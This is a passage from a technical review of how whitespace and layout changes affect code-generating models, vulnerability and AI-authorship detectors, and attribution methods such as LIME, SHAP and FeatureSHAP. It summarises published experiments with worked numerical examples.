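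Under the looser rule, most of the loss disappears. Magicoder's averages over the format edits are 83% in Java, 62% in C++ and 73% in JavaScript, and Qwen's are 81%, 63% and 68%. All six are within four points of the scores for unedited prompts. This suggests that much of the apparent fragility in the table is ordinary variation between runs. It doesn't prove that layout has no effect, because the averages include the edit to description comments and a majority rule can miss occasional failures. Separating the effect of layout from variation between runs would require running the unedited prompts five times and scoring them by the same rule.

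Some results for the older models are too extreme for that explanation. Splitting one line lowered CodeGen-2B's Java score from 56% to 2% and CodeGen-6B's from 55% to 3%, while InCoder-6B's only fell from 45% to 39%. Tabs lowered InCoder-6B's score from 45% to 7% in Java but only from 44% to 41% in JavaScript. A drop this large in one language may come from an error in preparing the prompts or cutting off the outputs, such as a split that left the Java code invalid, so it is weak evidence of the typical effect of a line break.

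### Removing the layout altogether

Pan and colleagues made a much larger change by removing all optional layout from their gap-filling tasks, which they tested on ten models. Their 1,317 problems come from McEval, a benchmark that experienced developers wrote separately for each language. Of these problems, 355 are in Java, 330 in Python, 318 in C# and 314 in C++. They put all the code into a standard style before removing anything, so they compare tidy code with compressed code rather than two styles that people use.

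Average accuracy across models and languages hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3, the largest of the open-weight models, solved 79.1% of the problems with normal layout and 80.0% without it. The code in the prompts used 24.6% fewer tokens without it. That is more than the 4% to 15% savings on ordinary source files in the previous section, perhaps because those figures came from GPT-4o's tokenizer alone, while 24.6% is an average over the tokenizers of ten models.

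Removing only one element, either the indentation, the spaces or the newlines, gave less even results:

| Model | Effect on accuracy of removing one element | Average fall in output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7 | Less than 1.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | Less than 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini-1.5 | Significant drop for each element | 3.5% |

Removing part of the layout did more harm than removing all of it, which seems odd. Pan and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's sensitivity to partially formatted code. Fully compressed code may be more familiar to a model than code with line breaks but no indentation. However, the rarest patterns in *TokDrift* were not the most damaging, so unfamiliarity is at best a partial explanation.

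The models mostly kept writing code with normal layout, whatever the prompt looked like. Removing all optional layout from the input shortened the output by only 2.9%. This limits the savings, because output tokens cost more than input tokens. At the GPT-4o prices that Pan and colleagues give, $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a 24.6% reduction saves about 62 cents per million tokens of input code, but would save $2.46 per million tokens of output.

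They therefore tried to get the models to write compressed code as well. A carefully worded instruction cut GPT-4o's output by an average of 27.2% in Java, C++ and C# without lowering its accuracy. Gemini-1.5 also removed required spaces, as in the example in the first section, and its C++ accuracy fell from 67.2% to 11.1%. Because the drop came from writing invalid code, it is not evidence that Gemini misunderstands compressed code when reading it. Further training on just 50 compressed Java examples shortened output by 35.9% for Gemini-1.5 and 24.8% for GPT-4o, with no statistically significant change in accuracy.

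### How accuracy can stay level while answers change

At first sight, these results are hard to reconcile. In *TokDrift*, a few added spaces changed the correctness of about 8% of answers, while here the removal of nearly all layout left average accuracy where it was. One explanation is that the gains and losses cancel out. CodeGen-6B-mono provides a real example from Wang and colleagues. It solved 85 of the 164 HumanEval problems with spaces and 85 with tabs, but its Robust Relative score was 8.54%, which is 14 problems. Since the total stayed the same, seven of them must have gone each way:

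| | Right with tabs | Wrong with tabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with spaces** | 78 | 7 |
| **Wrong with spaces** | 7 | 72 |

Accuracy is 51.8% in both cases, although one answer in twelve changed.

The accuracy figures for DeepSeek-V3 leave the same question open. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.0%, so gains exceeded losses by 0.9 points. The model could have gained 0.9% of the problems and lost none, or it could have solved all of the 20.9% it had previously failed and lost another 20.0%, which would change the result on more than 40% of the problems. The true share is probably nearer the lower end, but it cannot be worked out from average accuracy. Pan and colleagues did compare the paired answers with a significance test, but the test checks whether gains and losses are out of balance, so it would not detect a large but even exchange.

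Offsetting changes can therefore explain why the tab results and most of the *TokDrift* results look different from a flat average. They don't explain the drop in accuracy with a blank line at the end of the prompt, where the ReCode models lost 79 answers and gained 30, or Gemini's drop in accuracy when one element was missing.

Differences between the experiments may explain some of the rest. Wang and colleagues changed the code immediately before the point where the model had to continue, and the model saw nothing after that point. Pan and colleagues also gave the model the code after the gap and a detailed description of the problem, which left less to guess. Many of their models were also much stronger. No study varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

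Average accuracy is the relevant figure for someone compressing thousands of prompts to save tokens, and the results are mostly reassuring unless the model is one like Gemini-1.5. A developer who reruns a single prompt after reformatting a file has more reason to care about the flip rate, because the model may be just as accurate on average and still get that function wrong.

### Code revision tools and newer models

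Code revision tools take code and a reviewer's comment, such as a request for a missing null check, and write the corrected code. Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026), in *Consistent or Sensitive?*, tested five such tools on 2,032 Java methods from real code reviews. They applied nine kinds of edit that preserve behaviour, producing more than 10,000 altered versions, and the share of correct revisions fell by up to 45.3%.

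This figure is weak evidence about the effect of layout, because none of the nine edits changed layout alone. They changed control flow, data flow or names, for instance by wrapping a method in a `try` block that passes on every error. Some spacing may also have changed, because the software that made the edits parsed each method into a syntax tree and then rebuilt the code.

The figure also leaves out any gains, because Pirouzkhah and colleagues tested each tool only on methods it had revised correctly before the edit. This is a sensible way to measure how often an edit breaks a correct revision. But the same approach would have shown a loss of 7 out of 85 problems, or 8.2%, for CodeGen-6B-mono with the tab edit, even though the model's overall accuracy did not change. Drops measured this way are therefore not comparable with the accuracy changes in the other studies.

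One of their findings may carry over to formatting. The tools failed more often when an edit was close to the lines that the reviewer wanted changed. Similarly, in ReCode, a blank line did more damage next to the point where the model had to write than further up. The tasks are different, so this is only a parallel, but it would be easy to test by moving the same formatting edit to different distances from the target line.

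The evidence on layout in this section comes from models released up to early 2025, with Claude-3.7 and DeepSeek-V3 among the most recent. The revision study is from 2026, but its tools use models of that period or older, including ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3. The flip rates of CodeGen or InCoder therefore shouldn't be applied to the models that programmers use in late 2026, though the problem may persist in those models because higher accuracy does not rule out offsetting changes.

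All four studies also score a single answer to a single prompt. A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs tests over many steps, so it may fix a mistake that these benchmarks would count as a failure. It could also make new mistakes. For example, an agent that edits a file by quoting the passage to be replaced would have to reproduce that passage's spaces and line breaks exactly.

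## What formatting edits do to classifiers of code

In many datasets used to train code classifiers, layout correlates with the label. Vulnerable and safe functions may come from different projects, and human-written and AI-written files from different sources, with different indentation and spacing. A classifier can then use layout to predict the label, even if layout has nothing to do with what the label means. This correlation is less useful to a model that writes code, because the tests used to evaluate its code don't check layout.

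### How layout becomes a shortcut

Training adjusts a classifier so that it makes fewer mistakes on its examples, and any pattern that achieves this will do. The first section's example, in which vulnerable code tends to come from projects that indent with tabs, might look like this in a dataset of 1,000 functions:

| | Tabs | Spaces |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerable** | 400 | 100 |
| **Safe** | 100 | 400 |

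The rule "tabs mean vulnerable" is right for 800 of these functions, although it uses no information about what the code does. If the test set is a random sample of the same data, the rule scores about 80% there too, so the usual evaluation doesn't reveal the problem. Converting every tab to spaces reveals it, because the rule then labels all functions safe. Its accuracy drops to 50%, and its prediction flips on all 500 functions that the edit changed.

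Real classifiers combine many such cues, so one edit usually has a weaker effect. The direction of the flips still helps to identify a shortcut. In this example, switching to spaces moves predictions only towards "safe", and switching to tabs moves them only towards "vulnerable". If the flips are caused only by unfamiliar subword tokens, there is less reason to expect one direction to dominate.

Projects also differ in their function names, comments and library calls, and reformatting leaves those in place. A detector that passes a formatting test may therefore still be recognizing the project instead of the flaw.

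### Vulnerability detection

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest test of layout alone, though a small one, in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*. They asked chat models whether a program contained a particular kind of vulnerability. They applied the layout edits to 12 short programs, six in C concerning writes beyond the end of a buffer and six in Python concerning database commands injected through user input. Half of the programs were vulnerable and half were patched. One edit inserted whitespace and another added a newline.

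Each model received every program with three prompts: a plain question, the model's best prompt without worked examples, and its best prompt with them. That makes 36 answers per model for each edit. The table shows how many of those answers changed from right to wrong.

| Model | Whitespace added | Newline added |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (chat-bison) | 4 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| PaLM 2 (codechat-bison) | 2 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
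| CodeLlama-34B | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 36 | 1 of 36 |

In total, 16 of 360 answers (4.4%) went from right to wrong. This is not a flip rate, because it leaves out answers that went from wrong to right. The 360 also includes answers that were already wrong and so could not get worse. The abstract's higher figures, wrong answers in 26% and 17% of cases, are for changed names and added library functions.

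None of the 16 losses occurred with the plain question. This doesn't establish robustness, because a model that gives every program the same answer is also stable. Ullah and colleagues asked CodeLlama the plain question ten times about each of four of these programs, and it called all four vulnerable every time, although two were patched.

Some of the losses may be ordinary variation between runs. The models ran at temperature 0, which should make answers repeatable, but GPT-4 and chat-bison, which account for eight of the 16 losses, still gave different answers to some identical prompts. For one vulnerable C program and one prompt, GPT-4 was right in only four of ten runs. CodeLlama's two losses are more convincing evidence that formatting matters, because they occurred with a prompt for which it had given the same answer in all ten runs on each of the four programs.

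A whitespace edit changed chat-bison's answer about one C function from correct to incorrect. The function replaces each `&` in a string with the five characters `&amp;` but reserves only four bytes per character. Its buffer holds 129 bytes, but 31 ampersands, the longest input permitted, need 155 bytes before the end marker. The model first classified the function as vulnerable, but for the wrong reason. Its explanation cited inputs of more than 32 characters, which the function rejects. After the edit, its answer was that the buffer was large enough.

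A larger study from the same year, *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023), tested trained detectors instead of chat models. It applied 11 kinds of behaviour-preserving edit to the data of six detectors. Its headline averages pool all 11, so they do not isolate the effect of layout. The study is still relevant to shortcuts because it varied the edits in both the training and test data. Training on edited code recovered about two thirds of the lost performance when the test set had the same edit, but none when it had a different one. The detectors had apparently learned to handle one particular edit but still relied just as much on irrelevant features in general.

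Risse and Böhme also built a set of 26,200 C functions, half of them vulnerable and half the patched versions of those functions. On average, the six detectors were worse than guessing at telling the two apart. A classifier that recognized only the project would do about as badly, because a function and its patched version come from the same project and usually share most of their layout. It would give both the same label and be right half the time. But a classifier that relied on function names would produce the same result, so we can't tell from this experiment which shortcut the detectors used.

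Attribution methods are another way to look for shortcuts. In *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) used three such methods to calculate how much each line contributed to a prediction, then compared the results with the lines known to be vulnerable. In one example, a CodeBERT detector correctly flagged a function whose flaw was on line 4, but lines 3 and 5 had driven the prediction. Across several detectors and datasets, non-vulnerable lines consistently had a strong influence on predictions.

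This comparison also does not isolate layout, because it measures where the evidence lies, not whether it is spaces or statements. Relying on other lines is not always a mistake. In the `&amp;` example, the line that writes one character too many is dangerous only because an earlier line sets the size of the buffer. A good detector should use both lines, even if the dataset marks only one as vulnerable.

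These studies therefore give good reason to suspect that vulnerability detectors rely on shortcuts, but they show little about how much layout contributes. The only figures for layout alone come from tests of three-year-old chat models on 12 programs.

### Detecting AI-written code

Language models have formatting habits, as people do, so a program's indentation may well reveal whether a model wrote it, even though indentation does not affect whether the program is vulnerable. DetectCodeGPT, a detector from 2025, inserts spaces and newlines into a file and measures how the probability of the text changes, on the grounds that machine-written code is more regular in its spacing and line breaks. But this evidence is easily lost, since anyone can run a formatter before submitting the file.

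Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, measured how much their own detector depends on layout. It uses two versions of a small code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, one trained further on machine-written files and the other on human-written files. For every subword token, it computes

```
score = log(probability under the AI version)
        - log(probability under the human version)
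```

If the AI version gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the human version gives it 0.3, the token's score is log 2, or about 0.69. The file's score is the average over all its tokens. Whitespace tokens count like any others, so layout can affect the file's score both through their own scores and through the context they provide for later tokens.

The human-written files came from public repositories. One model summarized each file as a specification, and another used the specification to write a machine-written counterpart without access to the original. Four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, each wrote some of the machine-written training files. No repository appeared in both the training and test data, so the detector could not classify test files by recognizing projects from its training data.

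The test set has 2,541 human files and 11,773 files with six kinds of AI involvement. In three kinds, a model wrote the whole file, either from a specification, from a specification but with a model absent from training, or by rewriting a human file it was given. In the other three, human code remained, and a model completed the file, refactored it in place, or filled in gaps.

To test how well code could be classified from layout alone, Xu and colleagues first trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on nine features: the average, spread and maximum of indentation, the number of distinct indentation levels, the shares of lines that were blank, indented with tabs or ended in spaces, the longest run of blank lines, and the number of lines. They then removed the layout from the test files and scored them again with the unchanged detector.

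The erasure had two levels, and both changed only whitespace. Soft removal made line endings uniform, deleted trailing spaces and reduced each run of blank lines to one. Hard removal also deleted all indentation and blank lines, and reduced each remaining run of spaces or tabs to a single space.

The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI-involved file scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written file. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

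| AI involvement | Whitespace probe | Detector, original layout | After soft removal | After hard removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from a specification | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.925 |
| Same, by models absent from training | 0.643 | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.941 |
| Full rewrite | 0.666 | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.914 |
| Completion | 0.539 | 0.711 | 0.699 | 0.675 |
| Refactoring | 0.600 | 0.810 | 0.789 | 0.741 |
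| Gaps filled in | 0.504 | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.619 |
| Average | 0.600 | 0.838 | 0.828 | 0.802 |

The probe reaches 0.64 to 0.67 on files written entirely by a model, so layout carries some information there, but it carries almost none where a model filled in gaps. Models tend to adopt the naming and layout of the surrounding code, which would explain the difference.

Hard removal lowered the detector's AUROC by an average of 3.5 points, where a point is 0.01. The largest drop, 6.9 points on refactored files, was more than a fifth of the detector's original margin over chance. On files written entirely by a model, the detector still scored 25 to 30 points above the probe. Xu and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on the code rather than its layout.

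The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The detector kept most of its ability to rank files after indentation and blank lines were removed, so it cannot rely mainly on them. The second half goes too far, for several reasons.

Hard removal leaves much of the layout in place. It keeps the line break at the end of every non-blank line, so an opening brace stays on its own line and a call split over four lines stays split. Like the one-line script in the second section, it also leaves `x+1` and `x + 1` different. The probe has no features for operator spacing, brace placement or line length either. Its score is therefore better read as a minimum for what layout can explain, although Xu and colleagues call it a ceiling. They also note that a more flexible classifier could extract somewhat more from the same nine features. Nor is the score purely a measure of layout, since one feature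 is the number of lines, and for completed files a probe given only the file's length did better, at 0.603.

The average loss in AUROC also understates the increase in errors. For full rewrites, AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.914, so the share of human–AI pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 2.8% to 8.6%. The effect may be greater still at the strict threshold that the paper recommends, where only 1% of human files are wrongly flagged. The paper gives no formatting results for that threshold, but in another of its tests, leaving out comments lowered the average AUROC by the same 3.5 points and reduced the share of AI-involved files caught at the strict threshold from 47.1% to 21.4%. Erasing layout may not have the same effect, but the small change in AUROC does not rule it out.

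Some of the 3.5-point loss may instead come from testing the detector on code unlike its training data. It was trained on normally indented files, so its scores could become less reliable when every line starts at the left margin, whether or not it used layout as evidence. Training a second detector on files without layout would show how much of the loss can be recovered.

The exception is the files with filled gaps, where AUROC rose by 1.7 points after hard removal. Xu and colleagues suggest that indentation was acting as noise. This is plausible because a model that copies the surrounding indentation makes its own lines look human-written. But hard removal also deleted blank lines and extra spaces inside lines, so the gain cannot be attributed to indentation alone. The paper gives no confidence interval for the gain, and the detector was weak on these files both before and after the removal.

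The paper also claims that layout does not explain the differences between detectors, but its test doesn't provide the evidence needed to show this. The paper rescored only the file-level version of the new detector, so the competing detectors could depend on layout more or less than it does. The test also left out the versions that point to individual lines or to blocks of 8 or 16 lines, and a formatter that splits or joins lines would change the units these versions score.

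Soft removal is the more familiar change, since many editors strip trailing spaces when they save a file, and it lowered AUROC by only one point on average. A full formatter replaces one layout with another, adding spaces and moving line breaks, which neither level of removal imitates. If the formatter's style resembles that of AI-written code, the detector could mistake formatted human files for AI-written ones. Xu and colleagues found that their detector wrongly flagged only 0.60% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, but they did not repeat this check after formatting the files. For a student or job applicant accused of using AI, the false-positive rate on formatted files matters more than the average AUROC.

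### Authorship identification

Layout is legitimate evidence of who wrote a file, so a loss of accuracy after reformatting does not indicate a fault in an authorship classifier. Suppose that one classifier identifies the correct author, out of ten, for 90% of files in their original layout, and that a second, trained and tested on formatted files, does so for 75%. The 15-point difference estimates how much layout adds to the other clues. Someone investigating a file in its original layout can reasonably use the first classifier. For code from a company that formats every file automatically, 75% is a more realistic expectation. The first classifier could be even less accurate on formatted files, because it relies on layout clues that formatting removes.

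Layout can still be a shortcut in authorship attribution if each author's files come from a single project, because the classifier may learn the project's style instead of the author's. Researchers can test for this with files by one author from two projects with different conventions, or with files by two authors from the same project. If the predicted author changes with the project's conventions, the classifier has learned the project's style, even if it scores well on a random sample.

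The same problem arises when several people edit one file. A programmer who adds ten lines to a colleague's file will usually follow the existing indentation, as a model does when it fills a gap. The probe's score of 0.504 on such gaps concerns models and whole files, so it does not measure how well people can be told apart. But it suggests that layout is most useful for identifying who set up a file and least useful for identifying who edited it later.

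## How LIME and SHAP score parts of a program

LIME and SHAP only alter the input and observe the prediction, so they need no access to the model's internals. They can reveal that a classifier relies on tabs only if tabs are among the parts of the input they hide.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a method for any classifier. To explain the prediction for one program, it takes five steps:

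1. Split the program into features, such as words.
2. Make many copies of the program, each with a random subset of the features hidden.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the predicted probability.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that estimates the probability from which features are present, using at most *K* of them. Its coefficients are the scores.

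Formally, LIME looks for the linear model *g* that minimizes

```
L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where  L(f, g, π) = sum over all copies z of  π(z) · (f(z) - g(z'))²
       π(z)       = exp(-D(x, z)² / σ²)
```

The symbols have these meanings:

- `x` is the original program and `z` an altered copy. `z'` describes the copy as a list with a 1 for each feature present and a 0 for each one hidden.
- `f(z)` is the model's predicted probability for the copy.
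- `g(z')` is the linear model's estimate of that probability: a constant plus the scores of the features present.
- `π(z)` is the copy's weight. `D` is a distance, for text usually the cosine distance, and `σ` sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows.
- `Ω(g)` is a penalty for complexity, which is zero for up to *K* features and infinite for more.

LIME selects *K* features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, because trying every possible set would take too long. It then fits the selected features' scores by least squares.

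The Python function `total` from the first section contains nine distinct words, counting names, keywords and the number `0`. With `σ` at 0.25 and the distance computed from the lists of ones and zeros, a copy missing one word has a weight of 0.95, while a copy with only one word left has a weight of 0.0008. The scores therefore mostly reflect the effect of removing a few words.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a shortcut much like those in the previous section. A classifier that separated posts about Christianity from those about atheism reached 94% accuracy, but LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. LIME could expose this shortcut because it was a word, but a list of word scores would not have shown a difference in the number of tabs.

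The random copies also make the scores somewhat uncertain. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to this sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base SHAP on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features and the result is the prediction. The score of feature *i* is

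```
φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of

       |S|! · (M - |S| - 1)! / M!  ·  [ f(S and i) - f(S) ]
```

`M` is the total number of features, `|S|` is the number of features in the set `S`, and `f(S)` is the prediction when only the features in `S` are present. The term in brackets is the change in the prediction from adding feature *i* to `S`. The fraction before it makes the sum an average over all the orders in which the features could be added.

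Suppose a detector rates a C function 90% likely to be vulnerable, and only two features affect that score: a call to `strcpy` and the use of tabs for indentation. Hiding the tabs here means replacing them with spaces.

| Indentation | Call to `strcpy` | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces | Hidden | 0.2 |
| Spaces | Present | 0.5 |
| Tabs | Hidden | 0.3 |
| Tabs | Present | 0.9 |

Adding `strcpy` raises the probability by 0.3 if it is added first and by 0.6 if it is added after the tabs, so its score is the average, 0.45. Adding the tabs raises the probability by 0.1 if they are added first and by 0.4 if they are added after `strcpy`, so their score is 0.25.

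The two scores sum to 0.70, the difference between the prediction (0.9) and the baseline (0.2), which is the prediction with both features hidden. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with this property and two others: a feature missing from the input gets a score of zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's scores don't generally have all three properties, because its weights and penalty are chosen heuristically. The proof assumes that the features and the way of hiding them have already been chosen, so it can't be used to decide whether tabs should be a feature.

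Computing the formula exactly requires a prediction for every combination of features, which is over a billion for 30 features. KernelSHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, instead fits a linear model to a sample of altered copies, as LIME does, but without a penalty and with a different weight for a copy that keeps *s* of the features:

```
(M - 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M - s))
```

`C(M, s)` is the number of ways to choose *s* features from *M*. With these weights and every combination included, the regression gives exactly the Shapley values. For the nine words of `total`, a copy with one word missing or only one word left has a weight of 0.111, while a copy with four or five words left has a weight of 0.003. KernelSHAP therefore gives nearly empty programs as much weight as nearly complete ones, unlike LIME in the example above.

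The SHAP library also has a partition algorithm for text. Ferret, another library of explanation methods, uses it by default. The algorithm arranges the tokens in nested groups, hides whole groups at a time, and divides each group's score among its members. This takes far fewer runs of the model, but a token's score depends partly on which neighbours share its group.

### Which features include whitespace

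Take the line `        s += x` from inside the loop in `total`, which starts with eight spaces. The way a tool splits it determines what can happen to those spaces:

| Unit | Features from this line | Score for whitespace |
|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens, with a token for seven spaces | seven spaces, `␣s`, `␣+=`, `␣x` | Seven leading spaces have their own score; each other space shares one with the text after it |
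| Lexical tokens | `s`, `+=`, `x` | None, unless the tool also includes Python's INDENT tokens |
| Words, as in the LIME library | `s`, `x` | None |
| Whole lines | the line and its line break | Shared with the code on the line |
| Top-level statements | none of its own: the line is part of the `for` loop | Shared with the whole loop |

Even if INDENT tokens are features, the width of the indentation has no score, because two spaces and eight produce the same token.

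The LIME library normally splits text with the pattern `\W+`, which is also the default in *Source code for lime_text* from DIANNA, a toolkit that builds on LIME. The pattern matches any run of characters other than letters, digits and underscores, and LIME treats these runs as separators. Spaces, tabs, line breaks, operators and braces therefore never become features, and they stay in place in every copy.

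The text masker in the SHAP library, the component that hides parts of the input, splits text into tokens with whichever tokenizer the user supplies. SHAP's tutorial *Using custom functions and tokenizers* includes the option of passing a tokenizer made for a language model. With a code model's own tokenizer, a run of spaces can be a feature and get a score. If LIME with its usual settings gives indentation no score and SHAP gives it a high one, the only reason may be that the two tools split the program differently.

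When part of a program has no feature of its own, its effect shifts to the baseline and the other features. If the features in the detector example are words, the tabs stay in every copy, and only the last two rows of the table remain. The baseline is then 0.3, and `strcpy` gets 0.60 instead of 0.45. Of the 0.25 that belonged to tabs, 0.10 has moved to the baseline and 0.15 to `strcpy`. The score still equals the prediction minus the baseline, so local accuracy holds even though the tabs have no feature. A developer would overestimate how much the detector relies on the dangerous call.

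Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with an example from image classification. If a model labels every sepia-toned photo "retro", scores for separate patches of the image cannot explain the prediction, because every patch has that tone.

### What masking does to layout

The LIME library can hide a word by deleting it. In the tutorial *LIME with code*, it also treats all occurrences of a word as one feature. If it deletes `s` from `total` in this way, the model receives:

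```
def total(xs):
     = 0
    for x in xs:
         += x
    return
```

The space that followed `s` is now part of the indentation, so the second line starts with five spaces instead of four and the fourth line with nine instead of eight. A tokenizer with tokens for runs of spaces usually encodes the longer runs differently. The score for `s` therefore includes the effect of this small layout change, although no feature represents layout.

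Replacing the word with a placeholder avoids the gap. LIME's placeholder is `UNKWORDZ`, and `UNKWORDZ += x` keeps its indentation and parses, because Python accepts the placeholder as a name. But hardly any real program contains that name. When ferret runs LIME, it swaps the placeholder for the model's mask symbol, which does not normally occur in source files either. According to a comment in ferret's code, masking tokens and removing them give different results with transformer language models. Both methods produce off-distribution inputs, which the next section discusses.

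Hiding indentation causes a problem specific to Python. If SHAP deletes the seven-space token from the line `        s += x`, one space remains, and the line no longer forms a valid loop body. In Java, the same deletion would change only the formatting. A high score for indentation may therefore be a formatting artefact in Java, but in Python it may show that the model uses the program's block structure, as it should.

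Deleting whole lines can also break Python code. Without the line `for x in xs:`, the line below it is indented too far, and without `s += x`, the loop has no body. Python can parse only nine of the 32 combinations of the five lines in `total`, and those nine include the complete function and the empty file. A line-level explanation of this function would therefore be based mostly on code that does not parse. Deleting a line that contains only a closing brace similarly breaks Java code.

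### Layout in two LIME systems

*Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (Wattanakriengkrai, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2020) presents Line-DP, an early system that uses LIME to find lines likely to contain defects. Line-DP first removes characters such as semicolons and equals signs, then counts how often each remaining token occurs in a file. A logistic regression model uses these counts to predict whether the file is defective. If the model predicts a defect, LIME scores the tokens. Line-DP then flags every line that contains at least one of the 20 highest-scoring tokens, and ranks lines with more of these tokens higher.

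Line-DP gives neither the model nor LIME any layout information, so a formatting edit doesn't change the predictions or token scores. It can still change the line ranking that developers see, because if a formatter splits a line between two high-scoring tokens, each new line has only one and ranks lower. Across 32 releases of nine Java projects, Line-DP found 61% of the defective lines on average but also flagged 47% of the clean ones.

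In *Can Highlighting Help GitHub Maintainers Track Security Fixes?*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained CodeBERT and a similar model, UniXcoder, to find the code change that fixes a known vulnerability. They removed all whitespace from the code, including tabs and line breaks, to shorten the input. They then ran LIME separately on the message describing the change and on the code, and kept only tokens that contained a letter or digit.

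Removing whitespace was enough on its own to keep layout out of the explanations. The restriction on tokens also excludes operators, which can matter a lot in a security fix. For example, changing `<=` to `<` can stop a loop from writing past the end of a buffer, but LIME could not highlight either operator under this rule.

Even with the restriction, LIME still highlighted words such as "are" and "its", so its choices were not reliably informative. Liu and colleagues compared LIME with a method that doesn't use the model and instead highlights distinctive words shared by the code change and the vulnerability description. They measured how much the ranking results changed when the model received only the highlighted tokens from the code. With CodeBERT on the test set, the average difference was 0.484 for LIME and 0.413 for word matching, where lower is better. LIME's highlights are therefore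 not necessarily the best guide to which tokens preserve the model's results, even when layout is not a factor.

### FeatureSHAP and its noise experiment

FeatureSHAP scores larger units than words. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a preprint, *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, and Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the evaluation in the journal version. Larger units require less computation, since grouping 200 tokens into eight features reduces the number of combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to 256. They also avoid scores for fragments of words, which developers find hard to interpret.

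FeatureSHAP explains generated text, which has no single probability to track, so it deletes features from the input, runs the model again, and measures how similar the new output is to the original. It compares code with CodeBLEU, which matches text, syntax and data flow, and summaries with BERTScore, which compares meaning. The final scores are shares that sum to 1.

When the input is code, FeatureSHAP uses a parser to find the function's signature and its top-level statements. Each feature runs from the start of one statement to the start of the next. For `total`, this gives four features (␣ marks a space and ↵ a line break):

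| Feature | Text |
|---|---|
| Signature | `def total(xs):↵␣␣␣␣` |
| First statement | `s = 0↵␣␣␣␣` |
| Loop | `for x in xs:↵␣␣␣␣␣␣␣␣s += x↵␣␣␣␣` |
| Return | `return s` |

The indentation before each statement belongs to the feature above it. This works well for deletion because all the top-level statements have the same indentation, so every combination that keeps the signature and at least one statement still parses. Deleting the signature, however, leaves the first remaining statement at the left margin and any later ones indented, which can break parsing.

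Under the splitting rule, whitespace always shares a score with code. In one of the paper's examples, a model summarizes a function that creates a computing instance, and the signature receives 45.53% of the total. That figure also covers the line break and the indentation of the next statement. They probably contribute little, but their share can't be determined from the combined score.

To test whether FeatureSHAP gives low scores to irrelevant text, Vitale and colleagues inserted an extra feature at a random position in each input. In one version, it was a nonsensical sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar. In the other, it was a feature from a different input in the same benchmark. They kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same, then measured the insertion's share of the total score. The table gives the range of averages across four models.

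| Task | Inserted feature | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Nonsense | 1.0–2.9% | 4.4–10.2% | 16.1–18.0% |
| Code generation | From another input | 0.9–2.5% | 6.7–10.7% | 14.6–17.0% |
| Summarization | Nonsense | 1.7–4.9% | 4.1–9.7% | 17.3–19.4% |
| Summarization | From another input | 1.7–3.5% | 4.9–12.3% | 16.3–19.0% |

Vitale and colleagues compared FeatureSHAP with TokenSHAP, an earlier method that scores individual tokens, by adding up TokenSHAP's scores over each inserted feature. FeatureSHAP had the lower average for every model, and its median was always zero. For features from other inputs, they also asked GPT-5-mini to estimate the scores from the prompt and the output, without running the model on altered inputs. GPT-5-mini's averages were still between 1.4% and 3.1%, lower than FeatureSHAP's in three of the eight comparisons.

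FeatureSHAP's result is less impressive than it looks because the selection of cases favors it. Deleting the whole insertion restores the original input, which produces the same output in all the selected cases. According to the paper, FeatureSHAP's general setting uses only the "essential" combinations of features. If these are the ones that leave out a single feature, the insertion gets a score near zero by construction. TokenSHAP has no such advantage, because it can delete part of an inserted sentence and leave the rest.

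The paper also refers to exact scores in this experiment, which would require testing all combinations. If the scores are exact, a score above zero isn't necessarily an error. A sentence that makes no difference to the complete prompt may still change the output when most of the prompt is missing, and Shapley values count both cases.

Features inserted from other functions may have brought some of their own indentation, but Vitale and colleagues never changed only the formatting, for example by adding blank lines, changing the indentation or swapping spaces for tabs. The low scores for irrelevant sentences and statements are therefore no evidence that FeatureSHAP's scores would stay the same after reformatting.

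## How formatting changes the attributions

After a formatting edit, LIME or SHAP may give the same function call a different score. There are four possible causes:

- The model uses layout, so the call really does affect the prediction more in one version than in the other.
- The edit changes the features, for example by making the tokenizer split a name in two.
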